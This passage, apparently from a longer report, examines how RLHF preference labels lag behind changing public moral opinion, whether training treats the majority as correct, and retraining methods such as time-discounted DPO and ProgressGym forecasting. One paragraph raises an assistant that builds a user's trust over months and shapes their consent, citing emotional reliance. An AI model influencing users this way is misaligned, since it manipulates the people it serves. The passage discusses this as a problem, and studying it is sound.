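One proposed explanation for why opinion changes faster on some issues than others is that almost everyone cares about harm and fairness, while mainly conservatives are also moved by appeals to authority, loyalty and purity. A position with better arguments about harm and fairness can therefore win over both liberals and conservatives. The case for same-sex marriage rests on fairness, and much of the case against it rests on authority and purity. On euthanasia and pornography, both sides have powerful arguments, so opinion moves more slowly. *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among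 Liberals and Conservatives* (Jansson and Strimling, 2025) tested this explanation by giving 375 people moral arguments on nine issues, and the results supported it.

The share of Americans who say premarital sex is always or almost always wrong fell from about 47 percent in 1972 to about 20 percent in 2024, but nearly everyone still condemns affairs. In *Sexual morality*, Downey conjectures that objections to immediate harm, such as the pain of a betrayed spouse, are more stable than objections based on religion or social norms.

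The theory can help a developer guess which labels will stop matching public opinion. On the question about getting rid of mice, for instance, the argument for a quicker death is about harm, so the theory predicts growing support for the snap traps. Views on medical testing on animals fit the theory. Almost two-thirds of Americans found it acceptable in 2001, but less than half did by 2025. Views on fur fit less well, because about six in ten Americans still find wearing it acceptable, much as in 2001, although the argument against it is also about harm.

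The recent decline in Republican support for same-sex marriage is also a problem for the theory, because the arguments about fairness haven't changed. It may explain changes over decades better than changes over the few years between data refreshes.

### Comparing the age of labels with the choice of annotators

In Gallup's polls, support for same-sex marriage rose 41 points from 1996 to 2025, or 1.4 points a year. At that rate, two-year-old labels lag about 3 points behind public opinion. Hardly any attitude has changed faster over so long a period, so this is close to the worst case for gradual change.

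The choice of annotators can cause a larger error. If a developer draws n people at random from a population in which a share p holds some view, the standard error of the result, which is the typical size of a chance deviation, is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.5 × 0.5/40) ≈ 0.08

for 40 people and an evenly divided public. That is 8 points, or nearly six years of change at the rate for same-sex marriage. On an issue as stable as affairs, a random sample of 40 would still typically be off by about 4 points, while two years of change would amount to about a tenth of a point.

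The combined error is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors. With 40 random annotators and labels two years old, the typical combined error is 8.4 points. Bringing the labels fully up to date reduces it only to 7.9 points. Using 400 random annotators instead of 40, with labels still two years old, reduces it to 3.8 points.

Annotators in a real pool produce unequal numbers of labels, which makes the pool less informative than its size suggests. If each person produces a share w of the labels, the pool is about as informative as 1/Σw² people who contribute equally. If 300 annotators divided their labels as unevenly as the workers in Anthropic's red-teaming project divided the attacks, they would be about as informative as 77 equal contributors, and the standard error would be 5.7 points instead of 2.9.

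Developers don't draw annotators at random, so collecting more labels reduces chance error but not the bias from hiring and screening. In Gallup's 2026 poll, 73 percent of college graduates supported same-sex marriage, so a pool of only American graduates would overstate public support by about 8 points, however large it was. The bias in commercial pools is unknown, because the published surveys of annotators cover age, nationality and education but not moral views.

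| Difference in support for same-sex marriage | Points | Equivalent at 1.4 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Labels two years old | 3 | 2 years |
| Standard error with 40 random annotators | 8 | 6 years |
| College graduates and people with a high school education or less | 14 | 10 years |
| Adults under 35 and those aged 55 and over | 26 | 19 years |
| Democrats and Republicans | 50 | 36 years |

On most issues, who answered matters more than when they answered, at least while the labels are only a few years old. The age of the labels matters relatively more as the annotator pool gets larger and more representative. With about 320 randomly chosen annotators, chance error is no larger than the error from using two-year-old labels on a fast-moving issue. With more annotators than that, the age of the labels is the larger problem.

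Because RLHF amplifies majorities, small errors matter most when opinion is almost evenly divided. Suppose support for one of two answers rises from 48.5 to 51.5 percent. With the penalty weight β at 0.1 and equal starting odds, retraining on current opinion would raise that answer's share of the finished model's replies from about 35 to 65 percent. A rise in support from 65 to 68 percent would make practically no difference. RLHF amplifies sampling error in the same way, so amplification doesn't change whether that error is larger or smaller than the shift in opinion. But labels that are only two years old can make the model favor an answer that has just lost its majority.

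### When the date matters more

Some opinions change too quickly for these averages to apply. British support for letting people change the sex on their birth certificates fell by 23 points between 2019 and 2022, during an intense debate about reforming the law. At that rate, labels two years old would be about 15 points out of date, almost twice the standard error for 40 people. The survey's move online in 2020 may explain some of the drop. Still, Clery found that liberal views on transgender people had declined in every demographic group, so a more representative set of annotators in 2019 would not have prevented the error.

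Other large shifts have followed events. Support in Britain for higher taxes and public spending was 36 percent in NatCen's latest survey (2026), down 19 points since 2022, after the state had expanded during the pandemic. In a US election survey that Rosenfeld cites, the share who thought the country should have stayed out of Vietnam rose from 22.5 percent in 1964 to 56.9 percent in 1972. The war had changed by then, and people may have applied the same principles to new facts. A reward model trained on the 1964 answers would have been just as outdated by 1972 whether people's principles or only the facts had changed. Vaisey and Kiley also suspect that lasting changes of mind mostly follow major public events, which a developer can't predict when it schedules a refresh.

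New moral questions are harder still, because they have no long polling record from which to estimate a rate of change. Gallup first asked about changing one's gender in 2021, and acceptance has since fallen by 8 points. Whether a chatbot should encourage a lonely man to confide in it instead of his sister is an even newer question. Many labels on it could be non-attitudes, and opinion could move quickly once people form a view. A developer can't tell from a single batch of such labels whether it has the wrong annotators or has asked too early.

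Developers also keep some labels in use for years, so a small annual lag can add up. The total depends on the decade. Gallup found 42 percent support for same-sex marriage in 2006 and 61 percent in 2016, so labels from 2006 would have been 19 points behind after ten years. Labels from 2016 would be only 4 points off in 2026, because support rose and then fell again.

Old labels can even reflect more liberal views than the public now holds. Anthropic published HH-RLHF in 2022, when support peaked at 71 percent. If its crowdworkers had matched the American public on this issue, a reward model trained in 2026 on their labels would overstate present support by 6 points.

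Public attitudes change at different rates in different countries, so no single rate applies to a system used in many of them. For *Global Acceptance of Gay and Lesbian People* (2026), Gallup asked people whether their area is a good place for gay and lesbian people to live. The answers measure people's impressions of their neighbors more than their own views. Across 32 countries that have legalized same-sex marriage since 2006, the median share who said yes rose from below half in 2006 to 73 percent in 2015, then only to 76 percent in 2025. In countries that have not legalized it, the figure was only 26 percent in 2025.

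Differences between countries are also much larger than most changes over time. Ipsos (2026) found 80 percent support for same-sex marriage in the Netherlands and 16 percent in Türkiye, a gap equal to about 45 years of change at the American average rate. Attitudes can move in opposite directions too. In Spain, the share who considered homosexuality never or rarely justified fell from 70 percent in 1984 to 19 percent in 2022, while in India it rose by 13 points between 2004 and 2022. If a developer used one reward model for both countries, collecting new labels in Spain could move its scores closer to current opinion there but further from current opinion in India.

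## Whether training on these judgments treats the majority as correct

A reward model that matched public opinion perfectly could still be wrong, because the public can be wrong. Some critics argue that RLHF does not account for this. According to *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026), any fixed choice of morality for a language model "freezes a contingent moral snapshot as if it were universal."

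Written out as an argument, the charge is:

1. Preference labels record what some people chose.
2. The reward model makes those choices the standard of better and worse answers.
3. Nothing in training can show that this standard is mistaken.
4. Therefore, training treats current moral intuition as correct.

### A reward model from 1958

In 1958, 4 percent of Americans told Gallup that they approved of marriage between Black and white people. Suppose a developer had collected preference labels that year, and one prompt came from a white woman engaged to a Black man. She says her parents will be furious and asks what to do. Answer A advises her to marry him and suggests how to tell them, while answer B advises her to end the engagement. If 4 percent of annotators choose A, the Bradley-Terry formula gives B a reward 3.18 points higher than A's. With the penalty weight β at 0.1 and equal starting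 odds, the exact solution favors B by about 63 trillion to one.

The labels would look reliable. Two random annotators would agree on this pair 92 percent of the time, compared with about 73 percent for InstructGPT's annotators across all their comparisons. The reward model would correctly predict 96 percent of new labels on the question. Its average loss would be 0.17, compared with 0.69 for guessing. The few annotators who chose A would account for 77 percent of the model's loss, so a developer looking for careless annotators might well check them first.

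### How well the premises hold

Calling the labels "current moral intuition" overstates what annotators' choices show. In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, Kreuter treats RLHF as a form of survey design and content moderation, and finds that the preferences it collects are neither free-form nor pluralistic. The majority is also only a majority of the annotator pool, and when there are three or more answers, the one most annotators prefer can still lose, because the scores follow a Borda count.

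The reward model sets the standard during one stage of training, though pretraining, sample answers and written principles also shape the finished model. More importantly, "standard" can mean either a rule for combining preferences or a measure of what is right. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) warn against confusing the two. A developer can train on labels without believing that they are morally correct, just as a nurse can follow a checklist without believing that the checklist is what makes the treatment right.

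The conclusion therefore holds in the modest sense that the trained model acts as if the labels were correct. The woman in 1958 gets the same bad advice whether or not the developer believes they are correct, but that belief affects whether the developer has any reason to look for mistakes.

The claim that training can't reveal a mistake is the best supported of the three. The usual checks compare the reward model with more labels of the same kind. Tests of finished models often have the same limitation. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the ethical competence of language models and found that the evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgments.

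The 1958 labels could contain some evidence that the majority was wrong. If annotators usually preferred advice that let adults choose whom to marry, and only a handful of labels concerned interracial couples, the reward model might generalize from the other couples and score A above B. But this would count as a failure in the developer's measurements, and the obvious fix would be to collect more labels on interracial marriage until the reward model gave the majority's answer.

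Any correction to the majority's moral judgments has to come from outside the labels, for instance from a researcher who reads the model's advice and objects to it. Companies do make such corrections, so although training on the labels treats the majority as correct, the development process as a whole does not.

### Coyne's three roles for annotators

Whose judgment a developer treats as correct depends on the annotators' role. Coyne distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers don't have time to judge. They may provide evidence about facts (including moral facts, if there are any) or about what a community believes. Or they may have authority to decide how the system behaves, because they represent the people it affects.

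| Role | Whom to select | How to validate labels | How to combine labels | What the charge becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Designers' own answers; agreement among annotators | One verdict per item, with disagreement treated as noise | Training treats the designers as correct |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge or experience | Agreement among annotators | One verdict is often enough | Training treats the majority as a reliable guide to the truth |
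| Evidence about community views | A representative sample, or people who know the community's views well | Neither of these checks | Keep the proportions | Training turns a description of opinion into a rule of conduct |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Neither of these checks | Needs a separate argument about fairness | Training lets the majority decide even when it is wrong |

Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension, because OpenAI's researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences and hired annotators who agreed with them. On this reading, training treats the designers as correct, rather than the majority. If the designers of 1958 had approved of the marriage, they could have overruled 96 percent of their annotators and would have had no reason not to. If they had disapproved, the majority's agreement would have added nothing to their case. The model's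 moral judgments can improve as soon as the designers' do, but the designers can't learn anything from the annotators.

Anthropic's 2022 project comes closer to treating the labels as evidence, since Anthropic let crowdworkers define "harmful" and hoped for the "wisdom of the crowd." If the labels are evidence about moral facts, the charge applies almost exactly as written, because the developer is relying on most annotators being right. If they are evidence about community views, the 1958 reward model is accurate, because most Americans did disapprove. The mistake comes later, when the developer trains a language model to give advice based on those views.

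A decision can have authority without being right, as when a jury's verdict binds people who think it mistaken. Coyne compares annotators with this kind of authority to a "mini-legislature." A lone contractor doesn't have it, because it would require a random or representative group and a developer who had agreed to be bound by the group's decisions. Coyne finds this approach in jury learning, a method that lets a developer choose which groups' predicted votes should settle a question.

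But authority has limits, as the 1958 case shows. Virginia made interracial marriage a crime, and the US Supreme Court struck down such laws in 1967, decades before Gallup found majority approval. A perfectly representative panel would have had no more right than Virginia's legislature to keep the couple apart. Majority rule is also easier to accept for people who can lose one vote and win the next than for a small minority that loses every time.

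### When developers mix the roles

Some of these roles can't be combined. A developer can't treat annotators as representatives of the public and also remove those who disagree with the researchers. Evidence and authority are easier to combine. People may accept a jury's verdict, for example, both because juries tend to get things right and because their members are drawn at random.

Coyne finds confusion about these roles throughout published work. InstructGPT's annotators judged whether answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but their instructions didn't say by whose standards, so some may have guessed at company policy while others gave their own views. The reward model would then learn from a mixture of the two. Worse, a company might choose annotators who agree with its staff and then present their labels as the public's judgment, which would shift responsibility for bad answers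 onto people who had little say.

Coyne proposes separating the questions and using a different process for each: extension for tone, evidence about facts for medical doses, evidence about community views for offensiveness, and authority for political controversies. This is sensible, but someone must first classify each question, and that classification can be as dated as any label. In 1958, a developer could easily have treated a photograph of an interracial couple kissing as a question of offensiveness, and a representative survey would have accurately shown that the community found it offensive.

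### Disclaimers and product standards

OpenAI's InstructGPT team wanted to show that RLHF could align a model with one particular group for one particular use. The team wrote that it was not claiming that its researchers, annotators or customers were the right source of preferences, and it said that no system could match everyone's preferences at once.

The disclaimer shows that the researchers don't believe their annotators were morally infallible, but it doesn't change the scores. Training on the same labels produces the same reward model whether or not the researchers doubt them, so the disclaimer helps users only if those doubts lead someone to check and revise the labels.

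A related reply is that a company needs a standard for its product, and a product standard is not a moral theory. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues partly support this reply. They argue that annotators mostly judge whether an answer is good of its kind, such as whether it follows the instructions, and that a model only uses these judgments as data to learn an approximate standard for its role. Coyne adds that companies have some right to decide how their own products talk.

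Treating these judgments as house policy works well for tone. A hotel can tell its staff how to greet guests without a theory of courtesy. But in 1958 many American hotels also had a policy of turning away Black guests, and calling it policy did not excuse it. Advice about whom to marry, or whether to deceive a lender, has moral consequences even if the company did not set out to write a moral theory.

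### Majorities as evidence

A developer can also accept that annotators make moral mistakes and argue that their combined judgment is still good evidence. The usual support for this is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a question has one right answer and one wrong one, and each voter independently has the same probability p of being right. The probability that a majority of n voters is right (for odd n) is

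P(majority right) = sum over k > n/2 of C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. If p is above one half, this probability rises toward 1 as the group grows. With p at 0.6, a majority of five is right 68 percent of the time, a majority of 41 about 90 percent, and a majority of 101 about 98 percent.

When p is below one half, the theorem implies that the majority of a larger group is less likely to be right. With p at 0.4, the majority in a group of 101 is right only about 2 percent of the time. If approval is the right answer to the engaged woman's question, a single random annotator in 1958 had a 4 percent chance of choosing it, and the majority in a group of five had a 0.06 percent chance.

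Even if p describes moral questions in general, rather than the one on which a society did worst, the theorem doesn't justify treating the majority as correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who never speak to one another can still make the same mistakes, because they share evidence, concepts and circumstances. Annotators read the same guidelines and the same two answers, and many grew up with similar ideas about family and race.

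Suppose this shared background helps on 80 percent of questions, and each annotator is right on those 70 percent of the time. On the other 20 percent it misleads, and each annotator is right only 20 percent of the time. A single annotator is then right 60 percent of the time overall. Adding annotators brings the majority's accuracy closer to 80 percent but never above it, because a larger group is more likely to get the misleading questions wrong.

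Developers could try to reduce the shared errors by recruiting annotators with different backgrounds. In a 2024 paper on culture and values in RLHF, Barman, Lohse and de Regt argue that people often see blind spots only when they compare viewpoints, and that marginalized groups can notice what others miss. But annotators usually work alone and never read each other's reasons. If 10 percent of a pool sees a problem that the rest do not, the reward model mainly captures the fact that they are a minority. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people a potential harm would affect most, partly because they know more about it.

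Recruiting different annotators may not remove some shared causes of error. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines what follows for AI alignment from arguments that use the evolutionary origins of human values to cast doubt on those values. If evolution favored some moral intuitions because they helped our ancestors survive, regardless of whether they were true, every annotator could share the resulting errors.

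Condorcet's theorem also assumes that each voter chooses between exactly two options, as *Bridging Dependence* (2026) notes, so it covers a single comparison better than a ranking of nine answers. It further assumes that the question has a right answer, so a developer who says that moral questions have none can't cite the theorem to defend the labels.

The labels still have some value as evidence. If 40 people from different walks of life say that a reply to a grieving widow is cruel, it probably is. But the labels are much weaker evidence in cases where a whole society may share a mistake, and the charge is about those cases.

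### Consensus or a company's moral theory

The best practical defense of present consensus is that a company that ignored its annotators would have to decide for itself what is right. Its staff might be eccentric, self-interested or mistaken, and nobody outside could overrule them. Coyne warns that extension risks elitism and paternalism for this reason. A bad majority view is at least familiar, and people have had time to organize against it.

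This is a good argument against letting a few employees impose their boldest moral ideas on everyone, but a weaker one for RLHF as companies practice it, because annotators who are chosen by a company and follow its guidelines do not represent a public consensus. Schuster and Kilov argue in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025) that where people reasonably disagree, none of RLHF, crowdsourcing and constitutional AI gives enough reason to think controversial answers are correct, or enough political legitimacy to impose them anyway.

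Developers can also choose an option between majority opinion and a full moral theory. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, propose training models to be competent within fixed limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and to adapt to different values only within those limits. They argue that people say they want accurate and honest answers but give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, so the limits would protect what people want on reflection. Where possible, developers would judge answers by their results. For advice on repairing a friendship, for example, they would check whether the friendship recovered.

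This proposal would have helped the engaged woman in 1958 in one respect, because the user's own goal decides what counts as a good result. If she wanted to marry, advice to leave her fiancé would have failed. Lawfulness is more of a problem because the marriage was a crime in Virginia. Kazeev and Phan define the rule of law by how predictably and impartially officials apply the rules, and they treat unjust statutes, which were this couple's main problem, as a separate issue.

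Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that the people affected by a system negotiate the norms for its role. This is a form of contractualism, the view that moral rules are those that people could fairly agree on. In one version, a rule is unacceptable if anyone could reasonably reject it. An interracial couple could reasonably reject a rule against their marriage even if most people wanted one, so contractualism gives grounds for calling a majority wrong, which counting labels does not. The difficulty is deciding which objections are reasonable, since most white Americans in 1958 presumably thought their own objections to interracial marriage were.

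### From what people chose to what is right

In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that these difficulties do not come only from the choice of annotators. The argument draws partly on David Hume's observation that facts alone never entail a conclusion about what ought to be. A label is a fact about what an annotator chose. Someone who picked B in 1958 might have done so out of conviction, conformity, whim or a misreading of the question, and the label would be the same. More labels would give a better estimate of what people choose, but not of what they should choose.

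This is correct, but it proves less than it seems to, because one extra premise would close the gap, such as "what most people believe after careful thought is probably right." Spizzirri replies that such premises only move the problem elsewhere. They do, but everyone who reasons about morality needs a premise of this kind, so this is not a special fault of RLHF. The premise becomes implausible, however, when it has to fit the actual data: "what most contractors clicked on, under a company's instructions and often in a hurry, is probably right."

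Insisting that there are objective moral facts does not help much. As Spizzirri points out, a developer would still need to know whether the labels reflected those facts or only the annotators' biases.

Spizzirri also draws on Isaiah Berlin's view that some values have no common measure. If annotators split evenly on whether the woman should accept the job abroad or stay near her father, the two answers get equal scores. Suppose slightly higher pay then raises the score for taking the job by 0.1 points. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02 and equal starting odds, the exact solution to the training objective is a model that recommends the job 99 percent of the time. Yet if a career and a father's company really have no common measure, slightly higher pay shouldn't settle the choice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a good assistant would help her make an informed choice without claiming that either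 option is better.

Spizzirri's remaining argument is that AI systems change the world in which people formed their values. An early annotator might have taken "consent" to mean that the user said yes. Once an assistant has built a user's trust over months, a yes may partly result from the assistant's own influence, and the old labels don't distinguish the two situations. Spizzirri thinks retraining can't solve this, because new labels still use the old concepts. That seems too strong, since people do notice such distinctions, and OpenAI added guidance on emotional reliance once the problem was apparent. But the reward model keeps scoring responses by the older concept until somebody notices.

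Together these arguments show that a fixed set of labels can't settle moral questions permanently, but they don't show that RLHF is useless. Spizzirri accepts that fixed specifications are often adequate for limited tools that people monitor, and even the 1958 reward model could have helped someone write a thank-you letter.

### Snap choices and considered judgments

Philosophers who treat moral intuitions as evidence usually count only some of them. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls relied on considered judgments, which are judgments made in conditions that favor good judgment. He set aside judgments that people make hesitantly, when upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer.

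Many preference labels would fail Rawls's standard. Annotators often work against a timer, a reviewer's approval may affect their pay, and some labels are non-attitudes, meaning answers from people who have no real opinion on the question. A developer could get closer to the standard by paying annotators for time to think, asking them how sure they are, and returning to difficult cases on another day.

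Yet these filters would have removed few of the 1958 labels, because they screen out carelessness rather than prejudice. Many people who disapproved of interracial marriage were calm and sure of themselves, and had nothing to gain.

Rawls described a further step, in which people compare their judgments about cases with general principles and revise whichever seems less secure until the two fit together. He called this state reflective equilibrium. An annotator in 1958 might have believed that adults should choose their own spouses and also that a particular interracial couple should not marry. Asked to defend both beliefs, she would have had to find a relevant difference between this couple and others, give up the principle, or change her mind about the couple. She would have had to face the conflict, but she might have resolved it badly by deciding that the principle applied only within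 a race.

A comparison between two answers gives her no chance to do so. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) points out that preference data capture the result of moral reasoning but not the reasoning, which makes it hard to distinguish genuine progress from arbitrary change. *Moral Change or Noise?* also finds that methods based only on choices do a poor job of showing how and why people's moral preferences change. If the annotator switched from B to A in 1959, the developer would have two conflicting labels and would not know whether she had thought of a better argument or misread the screen.

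### The idea of moral progress in RLHF

A reward model trained once implies no view of moral progress, because its only measure of a better answer is the labels it already has. The 1958 model would have kept advising women to leave their fiancés for as long as anyone used it.

Regular retraining adds only conformity to later opinion. New labels replace or outweigh old ones because they are newer, whichever way opinion has moved. A reward model that followed American support for same-sex marriage as it rose and then, in recent years, fell would have scored well on accuracy both times, so its developer could not cite accuracy to call the first change progress without saying the same of the second. Spizzirri calls the result "a fresher dead snapshot," which is harsh but fair where only the labels change.

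Gradual correction is more ambitious because it requires a reason to think the new judgments are better than the old ones. RLHF leaves room for such reasons in the parts that people write and argue about, such as the guidelines for annotators. Researchers who notice that the guidelines ignore a harm can revise them and explain what was wrong, and others can disagree. If the developer in 1958 had rewritten its instructions so that race no longer counted against a couple, annotators following them would have started to prefer answer A long before most of the country did. A worse developer could have used the same power to move the labels in the opposite direction.

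## Methods for retraining as judgments change

A developer that collects new labels can discard the old ones, give them less weight, or use them to forecast future labels. Researchers have published algorithms for all three but tested them almost entirely on simulated changes of opinion.

### Replacing the old labels

The simplest method is to drop the old labels and train again on new ones. The developer can continue from the last model or start afresh from the original one:

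continuing: next model = train(last model, newest labels)

starting afresh: next model = train(original model, newest labels)

Continuing to train an existing reward model on new labels keeps what it learned in earlier rounds, including judgments the new labels don't address. Starting again from the original model removes what those rounds added but brings back the original model's associations.

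Old judgments can survive retraining, since experiments by Liu and colleagues and by Bhatia and colleagues suggest that preference training often leaves views from supervised fine-tuning in place.

*ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared two options, continuing to train the same model and starting afresh, in a test where the target values changed from century to century. A model that followed the changes perfectly would score 8. With DPO, continuing scored 7.0 and starting afresh scored 6.9. With RLHF, continuing scored 3.6 and starting afresh scored 4.3. Qiu and colleagues attribute the sharpest drops mainly to repeated training, which can leave a model unable to follow instructions.

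Some methods for repeated training instead try to protect earlier preferences. *LifeAlign* (2025) describes one that concentrates on new or uncertain preferences while preserving established ones. This is useful if the new labels cover a new subject, since a model that learns about medical advice shouldn't forget how to be polite. But if annotators who used to prefer glue traps now prefer snap traps, such a method could protect the old preference. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of this research, makes the same distinction and says that when the target itself changes, the main problem is conflict between old and new preferences rather than forgetting.

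A developer might also avoid retraining. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proposes showing a model recent comparisons and having it infer current preferences from them. The method also uses how long each person took to choose, because the choices alone don't give it enough information. That could be a problem with commercial labels, since a contractor paid per label may answer quickly to earn more rather than because the choice was easy.

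### Giving recent labels more weight

Discarding every old label is wasteful when opinion on most questions has hardly changed. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, keep the old labels but reduce their influence with age. They start from a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which the scores depend on the time t:

P(B over A at time t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(B, t) − r(A, t))))

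The method estimates only the scores for the present time, T. It fits them to all the labels, with each label's loss multiplied by a discount:

loss = −sum of γ^(T − t − 1) · log P(chosen over rejected at time T)

The newest labels come from step T − 1 and have a weight of 1. If γ is 0.95, labels one step older have a weight of 0.95, labels 14 steps older about 0.5, and labels 50 steps older about 0.08. If γ is 1, all labels have equal weight, as in ordinary training. Son and colleagues apply these weights to DPO and call the result non-stationary DPO, but the same weights would work for a separate reward model.

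In the earlier mouse example, the snap traps took the lead only after the sixth new batch of labels. With a discount of 0.95 per batch, they would lead after the fourth, and with 0.8, after the second.

Faster tracking makes the estimate less precise. With a discount factor of 0.95, the weights of all the labels add up to about 20 steps' worth of data, however long the developer has been collecting it. Because older labels still contribute a little, the estimate is about as precise as one from 39 equally weighted steps.

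Suppose a developer has collected 20 labels a month on one question for 100 months, each from a different randomly chosen person. Opinion is close to evenly divided, and support for one answer is rising by 1.4 points a year, the average rate for same-sex marriage between 1996 and 2025. The errors, in percentage points, would be:

| Monthly discount | Typical chance error | Lag behind current opinion | Combined |
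|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 0.95 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 0.8 | 3.7 | 0.5 | 3.8 |

So even on one of the fastest-moving questions in the polls, the steeper discount is worse than the mild one. When opinion on a question is stable, there is no lag to remove, so any discount only adds chance error. Non-stationary DPO applies one discount to the whole dataset, which can't suit both same-sex marriage and marital affairs.

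Son and colleagues derive a suitable discount for a simplified kind of model:

γ = 1 − √(B / (d · T))

Here B is the most that preferences could have changed in total, d is the number of features that describe an answer, and T is the number of steps. They also prove a limit on how far the trained model falls short of the best one for current preferences. Halving that limit takes about 16 times as many labels, compared with four times for standard methods when preferences stay fixed. The developer has to know B to use the formula, but nobody knows in advance how far moral opinion will move.

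The method also needs a date for every label, which many public datasets lack. Developers also refresh their data because the language model's answers change, and discounting labels by age doesn't address that. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a separate problem and explains that even unlimited labels on the original model's answers may not produce the best result.

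### Tests with simulated drift

In a small mathematical test, Son and colleagues created 20 comparisons for each of 100 time steps. The preferences stayed fixed for 33 steps, changed gradually over the next 33, and were then fixed again. Non-stationary DPO predicted more than 80 percent of current preferences correctly for any discount between 0.5 and 0.97, and clearly beat ordinary DPO. Using just the most recent steps worked about as well, but only if the researchers chose the right number.

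They then fine-tuned a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters on three datasets whose labels changed over 100 steps:

| Source of the changing labels | How they changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Survey answers on global issues | Gradually, from American opinion to German, Japanese or Brazilian opinion | Above 60% accuracy with the discount, around 55% without |
| UltraFeedback prompts | Suddenly, from one reward model's choices to another's | Discount ahead by up to about 20 points |
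| HH-RLHF harmlessness prompts | Suddenly or gradually, between a helpfulness score and a safety score | Discount ahead by more than 10 points when the change was gradual |

The discounted method's advantage was largest when the change came late and affected most of the labels. In one UltraFeedback test, the labels changed at step 81, so only 20 percent of them reflected the new preferences. With a discount of 0.95, those labels carried about 65 percent of the total weight. When the labels didn't change, the discounted method matched ordinary DPO. Adding the time step to the prompt in ordinary DPO made no meaningful difference.

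All of this drift was synthetic. No annotator changed their mind, and the researchers used the difference between American and German opinion to simulate change over time. From the survey data, they kept only answers on which the two countries differed by at least 20 points, and few attitudes change that much even in ten years.

The HH-RLHF tests also used information a developer wouldn't have. The researchers calculated the discount from the step at which the labels changed, which gives about 0.76 for a change at step 81 and 0.91 for a change at step 51. The other two tests are fairer because they used a discount of 0.95 throughout.

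With real labels, the newest batch may differ from earlier ones because the developer rewrote the guidelines or hired new annotators, or because annotators gave unstable answers. *Moral Change or Noise?* raises this last possibility about moral preferences in particular. Giving older labels less weight shifts the reward model toward the newest batch regardless of which of these caused the difference.

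### Forecasting future labels

A developer who keeps retraining a model on new labels is still training it on what people currently think. In the funding proposal *Moral Progress in AI to Prevent Premature Value Lock-in*, Qiu argues that even repeated RLHF could therefore lead to value lock-in, where one set of values becomes dominant and very hard to change. Qiu and colleagues built ProgressGym to study this problem, and it includes methods that forecast people's future preferences and train a model on the forecast.

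To get a long record of changing values, the project's researchers gathered 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022, mostly in English, including books, newspapers and legal documents. They continued pretraining Meta's Llama 3 separately on the text of each century from the 13th to the 21st, in two model sizes, which produced 18 models. They then trained these models to follow instructions, using about 3,000 exchanges that GPT-4 had classified as timeless and value-neutral. Each model stands in for people of its century and supplies the preference labels. The published tests use only the smaller models.

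To compare values, the researchers asked each model 5,104 moral questions and condensed the answers into 19 numbers, such as how strongly the model favors loyalty to a group. They then measured how similar two models' profiles were, with 1 as a perfect match. ProgressGym has three tests:

- Following: after training on a century's labels, how similar is the model to that century's stand-in?
- Predicting: how similar is it to the stand-ins for later centuries?
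- Co-evolving: the stand-in also learns from the model's answers, and the score depends on how similar it becomes to later centuries.

The forecasting method works on one pair of answers at a time. In the example of the woman in 1958 whose parents objected to her engagement, a label is +1 if it favors the advice to marry and −1 if it favors the advice to end the engagement. If the stand-in for the 20th century gives −1 and the one for the 21st gives +1, extending the straight line gives +3 for the 22nd century. The program treats this as a strong preference and puts three copies of the pair in the training data. It allows at most five copies of any pair.

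Extrapolating with a curve can give a very different forecast. Suppose the labels are −1 for the 19th century and +1 for the 20th and 21st. Although the labels have leveled off, a parabola through these three points falls to −5 two centuries later, so the forecast is again that the woman should leave her fiancé.

Qiu and colleagues describe the forecasts they tested inconsistently. In a theorem in their appendix, a first-order forecast is a straight line and a second-order forecast is a parabola. But by the formula in the main text, a first-order forecast repeats the latest label and a second-order forecast is a straight line. If the main text is right, first-order forecasting is the same as following the latest label without forecasting, and any difference between the two methods' scores is noise.

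The scores below are for the better of the two variants, continuing or starting afresh:

| Method | Following, RLHF | Following, DPO | Predicting, RLHF | Predicting, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain following | 4.3 | 7.0 | 23.3 | 31.7 |
| First-order forecast | 6.2 | 6.9 | 27.2 | 31.3 |
| Second-order forecast | 6.8 | 6.7 | 29.5 | 30.1 |
| Maximum possible | 8 | 8 | 45 | 45 |

First-order forecasting never had the best score. With DPO, plain following scored highest even on the prediction test, where forecasting was expected to do best. With RLHF, second-order forecasting scored highest on both tests, which Qiu and colleagues attribute to its being less prone to sudden collapses. In the co-evolving test with DPO, second-order forecasting scored 39.0 and plain following scored 36.7. The researchers call all these results exploratory and "far from conclusive".

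Gallup's figures on same-sex marriage allow a rough check of the method against real opinion. Support was 27 percent in 1996, 42 percent in 2006 and 61 percent in 2016. A straight line through the last two figures predicts 80 percent for 2026, and a parabola through all three predicts 84 percent. The actual figure was 65 percent, so a developer who kept the 2016 figure would have been much closer. This is only one attitude, and a forecast made in 2006 would have done well, but the method cannot predict when a trend will stop.

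ProgressGym's forecasts are also hard to use in practice because they need labels on the same pairs of answers at every time step, and developers rarely repeat a comparison from one year to the next. The labels record only which answer the stand-in preferred. If real labels recorded only the majority's choice, the rise in approval of interracial marriage from 4 percent in 1958 to 36 percent in 1978 would not show up.

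### Counting whatever came later as progress

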